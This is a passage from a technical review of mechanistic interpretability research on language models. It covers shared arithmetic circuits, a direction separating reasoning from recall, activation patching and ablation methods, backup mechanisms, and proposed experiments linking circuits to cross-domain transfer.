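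Model size can't explain differences between questions within one model, so this part of the evidence is stronger. For each question, de Varda and colleagues added up the scores of the neurons in the digit circuit to get a "loading", which estimates how much of the model's preference for its answer passes through that circuit. Models were more often right on questions with a higher loading, with a median correlation of 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. Some of this correlation could arise because long sums are harder in every format. Comparing sums of equal length would help to check this.

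A low loading predicted failure better than a high loading predicted success. The models were almost always wrong when the digit circuit was barely involved. They were right more often when it was strongly involved, but could still fail for other reasons. Near-certain failure at low loading is less informative in Italian, where the typical model failed 93 percent of all questions, than in English, where it got over a third of the sums right.

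De Varda and colleagues confirmed the pattern with real activation patching. They moved the digit circuit's activations from the original version of each question into the version with the signs reversed. The more this restored the model's preference for its original answer, the more likely the model was to have answered correctly. The relationship was much weaker when they patched random neurons from the same layers.

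In one Llama model, they also compared the loading with a simpler predictor, the model's uncertainty about the first part of its answer. In English, the two explained about the same share of the variation in correctness (11.0 and 11.9 percent), but in Spanish, uncertainty explained 20.4 percent and the loading only 5.3 percent. A developer who only wants to predict mistakes may therefore do better with the model's uncertainty, though the circuit is useful for explaining why the mistakes happen.

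### Whether common neurons do the same job

Two tasks could use the same neurons for different computations. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect this. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) investigated it by comparing how three Llama models handle arithmetic written as symbols, Python code and word problems. They labelled each neuron by the pattern it responded to, such as results within a certain range or numbers that leave a particular remainder after division. A neuron could have several labels.

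Among the neurons common to all three formats in the largest model, an average of only 30.6 percent had exactly the same labels in each format. The figure was 53.9 percent for addition and 20.1 percent for multiplication. But the labels overlapped by 75 percent on average between any two formats, far more than chance. Most of these neurons seem to have similar functions across formats, but often not identical ones.

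Naganna and colleagues also studied problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another. Copying the common neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97 percent of the addition and subtraction errors and 80 to 85 percent of the multiplication errors. Copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none. They conclude that most failures come from the activations in a common circuit, not from the model using a different circuit.

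The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The researchers copied activations at the last position before the answer, from layer 16 onwards. A simple program could read the answer from the model's state by layer 19, so the copied activations probably contained the answer itself. The experiment is strong evidence that the model writes out an answer in the same way in all three formats, but the failed run may have gone wrong earlier, in a part of the model that differs between formats.

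A researcher could avoid this problem by copying activations between two questions whose correct answers differ but have the same letter. Suppose a maths question asks whether 40 passengers exceed a limit of 30, and the correct answer, "yes", is option A. A contract question asks whether 20 days' notice is enough when the contract requires 30, and the correct answer, "no", is also option A. The researcher copies the activations of the common neurons from the maths question into the contract question. If these neurons represent "the number is above the limit", the model should switch to "yes", which is option B in the contract question. If they only carry the answer letter, the model should stay with A.

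Comparing mechanisms can also make one skill look like two. A model might contain two copies of the same procedure, one for contracts and one for word problems, in different neurons. The overlap would then be zero even though the reasoning was identical. Low overlap therefore shows that the tasks use separate neurons, but it doesn't show that they use different kinds of skill.

### A direction that separates reasoning from recall

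Other evidence points to something that many subjects have in common. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared a model's internal state on questions that need reasoning with its state on questions that need recall. They took the average state for each group and subtracted one from the other:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{h}_{\text{recall}}$$

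Here $h$ is the model's state at the last word of the question, and $r$ is a direction in the space of possible states. In four model families, the same direction separated reasoning questions from recall questions across subjects, question formats and languages. A question's position along this direction also correlated with GPT-4o's rating of how much reasoning the question needed (0.84 in one Llama model and 0.75 in a Mistral model).

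A direction can distinguish two kinds of question without having any effect on how the model answers them. Hong and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the model's state while it works:

$$h' = h + \alpha r$$

They used a positive $\alpha$ for reasoning questions and a negative one for recall questions. The average gains over four base models were:

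| Benchmark | Steered towards | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning questions | Reasoning | 7.7 |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 1.9 |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | Reasoning | 2.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, recall questions | Recall | 7.8 |
| PopQA (facts) | Recall | 1.3 |
| C-Eval, humanities (Chinese) | Recall | 2.7 |

The gains are evidence that the direction affects performance, but most are small, and Hong and colleagues used separate validation questions to choose the steering strength for each test. If the options included no steering, this procedure would rarely lower a score much. A random direction tuned the same way would be a useful comparison.

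Steering produced a larger gain, from 0 to 21 percent accuracy, on 184 questions that seemed to be on the wrong side of the divide. The starting score was 0 because the researchers had selected questions that the model got wrong. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so a model that switched to another option at random would get at least 11 percent right on average.

Hong and colleagues' best evidence that the direction concerns reasoning comes from GSM-Symbolic, a version of GSM8K with new numbers in the problems. Steering away from reasoning lowered scores on GSM-Symbolic more than on GSM8K, and a small amount of steering slightly raised GSM8K scores. They suggest that the models had seen GSM8K and could recall answers from memory. If so, the same direction affects whether a model works out an answer or recalls one in several subjects.

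### General control and specialised machinery

Han and colleagues found largely separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning, while Hong and colleagues found one direction that matters in many subjects. These results are compatible, because a single direction is a tiny part of a model's state. It could signal that a question needs reasoning, while different neurons carry out the reasoning for arithmetic and for social questions. Hong and colleagues also used smaller models, with at most nine billion parameters, compared with at least 24 billion for Han and colleagues.

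To test whether both findings hold for the same model, a researcher could steer it towards reasoning with its arithmetic neurons active and again with them disabled. If the steering direction works through specialised neurons, disabling those for arithmetic should remove most of the benefit in maths but leave the benefit in law.

The combination is easier to see in mixture-of-experts models, where each layer has many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each word. In *Ban&Pick*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded which experts a Qwen model used on different tasks. One was frequently active only on maths. Another was active for 66.9 percent of the text in code tasks and almost never elsewhere. A few were frequently active on every task, including one that often handled the words at which a line of reasoning can branch. But frequent use doesn't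 prove that an expert is important. When the researchers removed the maths experts one at a time, most removals made almost no difference.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes a larger common resource in Claude models. At any moment, part of a model's state typically represents about 25 concepts that the model is ready to put into words. Removing the strongest of these from Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely reduced its scores on sentiment classification, multiple-choice knowledge questions and finding answers in a text, but sharply reduced them on analogies, ciphers, translation and questions that require combining two facts. So these last four tasks, although very different, depend on a common store of intermediate results, even if other parts of the model specialise.

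Under this arrangement, maths training could raise a model's law score without changing the mechanisms specific to law, by making the model more likely to work things out or better at using the common store. This transfer would be a form of bringing out an existing ability.

### Short answers and long reasoning

Most of this evidence comes from models that answer immediately. Han and colleagues measured neurons just before a short answer, and Kean and Boix-Adsera turned off their models' thinking mode. The strongest current systems write long reasoning before they answer, and they may plan, check and backtrack in similar ways whatever the subject. A test that measures neurons only just before a one-word answer would miss any neurons involved in those steps.

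A circuit that is essential for direct answers may also matter less when a model writes out its reasoning. In the experiments with Claude, GSM8K scores fell much less after the ablation when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, probably because it could keep intermediate results in the text.

Han and colleagues examined longer output in one case, asking a Qwen model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. The answer had correct physics but poor grammar when they disabled the model's language neurons, and good grammar but wrong physics when they disabled its physical reasoning neurons. This result fits their account, but it comes from one question, and they disabled the top 5 percent of neurons instead of the top 0.1 percent.

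To study longer reasoning, a researcher could give the model the first few steps of a solution in two versions that differ only in whether the last step contains an error. She could then compare the neurons that lead the model to go back and correct an error in maths with those that do so in law.

### What different kinds of ablation measure

The accuracy losses that Han and colleagues report depend on how they disabled the neurons. In one Qwen model, they also tried two milder methods, setting the neurons to zero or to their average activation. The average loss within a domain, counting each domain equally, was then 4.5 to 5 points, compared with 18.3 points when they used misleading activations. The loss in other domains was about 0.6 points. The loss was still much larger within a domain than outside it, but the model kept most of its accuracy without these neurons.

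An example shows why the methods differ so much. Suppose a model's preference for the right answer is 5, of which 3 comes from the chosen neurons and 2 from the rest. Neutral activations remove the 3, which leaves a preference of 2, and the model still answers correctly. Misleading activations turn the 3 into −3, which makes the total −1, and the model answers incorrectly. Misleading activations can therefore change an answer when the neurons contribute more than half of the preference, while neutral ones can do so only when the neurons contribute all of it.

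*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts these methods on one scale, where the strength of an intervention is its dose, $\lambda$. The original activation is +1, the alternative version's activation is −1, and the midpoint is 0. Setting a neuron to zero, or to its average, gives a dose that depends on the question. Two studies that use different kinds of ablation can therefore disagree about a unit's importance even if they study the same circuit.

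### Backup mechanisms

Ablation can also make a unit look unimportant when other units compensate for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after researchers disabled one attention layer, later parts of the model restored up to about 70 percent of the lost signal. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the compensation directly. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right answer, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the other units made up the remaining 0.3.

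It looks as if the other units notice the damage and step in. Ahmad and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, based on true-or-false questions in four models. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the preference for the right answer. Some later units normally push against these neurons, and when a researcher removes the neurons, the opposition fades too. They found that a later unit's contribution follows a straight line:

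$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The first term is the unit's contribution when the main neurons carry no signal, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the unit responds to those neurons. Of the 81 later units they examined, 52 had a clearly negative $\gamma$, which makes them counterweights, and 16 had a clearly positive $\gamma$.

Suppose a main neuron contributes 5 to the right answer, other units contribute 4, and a unit that offsets the main neuron contributes −2, for a total of 7. If a researcher removes the main neuron, the offsetting unit has nothing to offset, so its contribution goes to zero. The total falls to 4, so the main neuron seems to contribute 3 instead of 5.

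Attribution patching doesn't avoid this problem. Its gradient includes the response of later units, so the neuron's score would also be about 3. It can miss a true backup altogether. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the right answer, a small change in one of them makes no difference, so both gradients are close to zero. Disabling one neuron would also make no difference, so researchers would have to disable both to find that the model needs one of them.

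Backup mechanisms probably don't explain the large contrast Han and colleagues found between domains, since they should reduce the losses within a domain too. But they make small losses hard to interpret. If disabling the maths neurons lowers the law score by one point, the model may not use them for law, or it may use them but have a good substitute. To distinguish these cases, a researcher can look for units whose contribution to the law answers changes when she disables the maths neurons, then disable both groups together. She should also disable equally large random groups as a control.

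### Linking circuits to transfer

These comparisons describe models that have finished training, and two tasks can share a mechanism without training on one improving the other. To test whether overlap predicts transfer, the researcher could measure how much the maths circuit overlaps with the circuits for ten other tasks before the maths training begins. She would then train several copies of the model on maths and several on irrelevant material, and check whether the tasks with more overlap gain more from the maths training. She should compare tasks with similar starting scores, since a task with a lower score has more room to improve and could gain more regardless of its circuit.

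If the contract score rises, she could also test whether the neurons that both tasks use are responsible. She would restore only those neurons' connections in the trained model to their values from before the maths training. If the gain in contract law disappears, but remains when she restores an equally large random set of neurons instead, then the gain depended on the changes that the maths training made to the shared neurons.
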